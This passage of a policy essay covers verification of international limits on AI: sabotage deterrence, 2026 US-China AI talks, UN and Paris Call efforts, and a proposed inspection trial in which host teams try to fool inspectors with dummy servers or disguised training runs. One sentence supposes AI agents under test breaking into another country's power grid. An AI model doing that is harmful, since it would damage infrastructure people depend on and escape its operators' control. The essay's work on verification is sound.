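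The other main doubt is about escalation. Bombing a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an act of war against a nuclear power. A leader might hesitate to order it on uncertain evidence, and a rival who expected hesitation would not be deterred. A false alarm could be as dangerous as a real project, since an ordinary failure in a data centre might look like an attack. Deterrence therefore requires much of the same information as a treaty, but there are no inspectors to supply it. The threat of sabotage could still help negotiations, because governments that fear it have more to gain from inspections that would prove them innocent.

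### Where diplomacy stands

Talks between the United States and China have produced a means of communication but no limits on AI. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026, which led to the two governments' first dialogue on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the dialogue in September as part of trade talks.

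Xi visited Washington later that month. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round due by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that they did not make clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Their public accounts also used different terms for the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", while *Urgent* (2026), the report from China's state news agency Xinhua, calls it artificial intelligence throughout.

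The summit brought no major breakthroughs, but a Beijing analyst quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) saw an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. A working channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for instance, AI agents that one country was testing broke into the other's power grid.

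Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In an interview afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but he also described a narrower rule, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. The agreement would be extremely hard to verify, because an observer can't tell whether an officer weighed a decision or just pressed a button. It also places no limit on how capable either country's AI may become.

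The United Nations has made the most progress on scientific assessment. In 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 independent scientists and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which plans to hold its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The panel resembles the commission that Ho and colleagues proposed. It can summarise evidence but not tell governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military AI.

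On 23 November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). His term ends in December, so the task falls to his successor. The United States and China also both have the Security Council veto that divided Baruch and Gromyko.

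A smaller group of six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. But the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

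These efforts cover assessment, communication and some early standards. None provides for inspectors.

### A joint inspection trial

Technical experiments have helped arms control before. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but some American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In 1988 scientists from each country set up instruments at the other's test site and measured an explosion there. Both countries ratified the treaty two years later.

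For AI, each government could offer one ordinary data centre of about 1,000 chips that did no secret work. The other country's inspectors would try to enforce an agreed limit there, while a team from the host country tried to break it. The hosts might install dummy servers, disguise a training run as customer traffic or submit the wrong model for testing. The trial should record how many violations the inspectors caught, how long that took, how often they wrongly accused the hosts, and whether they learned anything confidential. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to defeat the checks. The trial would cost a tiny fraction of what a frontier training run does.

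Each government could run the hardest test, finding a hidden site, without the other's permission. It could conceal clusters of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips in its own country and ask its intelligence officers to find them using only what a foreign service could see. Negotiators could judge how low a limit they could enforce from the smallest cluster the officers found reliably. If the officers found only the 10,000-chip cluster, a limit near 10²⁷ FLOP would be realistic for now, but one near 10²⁴ would not.

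If both governments agreed to hold the joint trial, that alone would show they were willing to let foreign inspectors into a working data centre. If either refused to open even an old site that held no secrets, better sensors and chips would be unlikely to change its decision.
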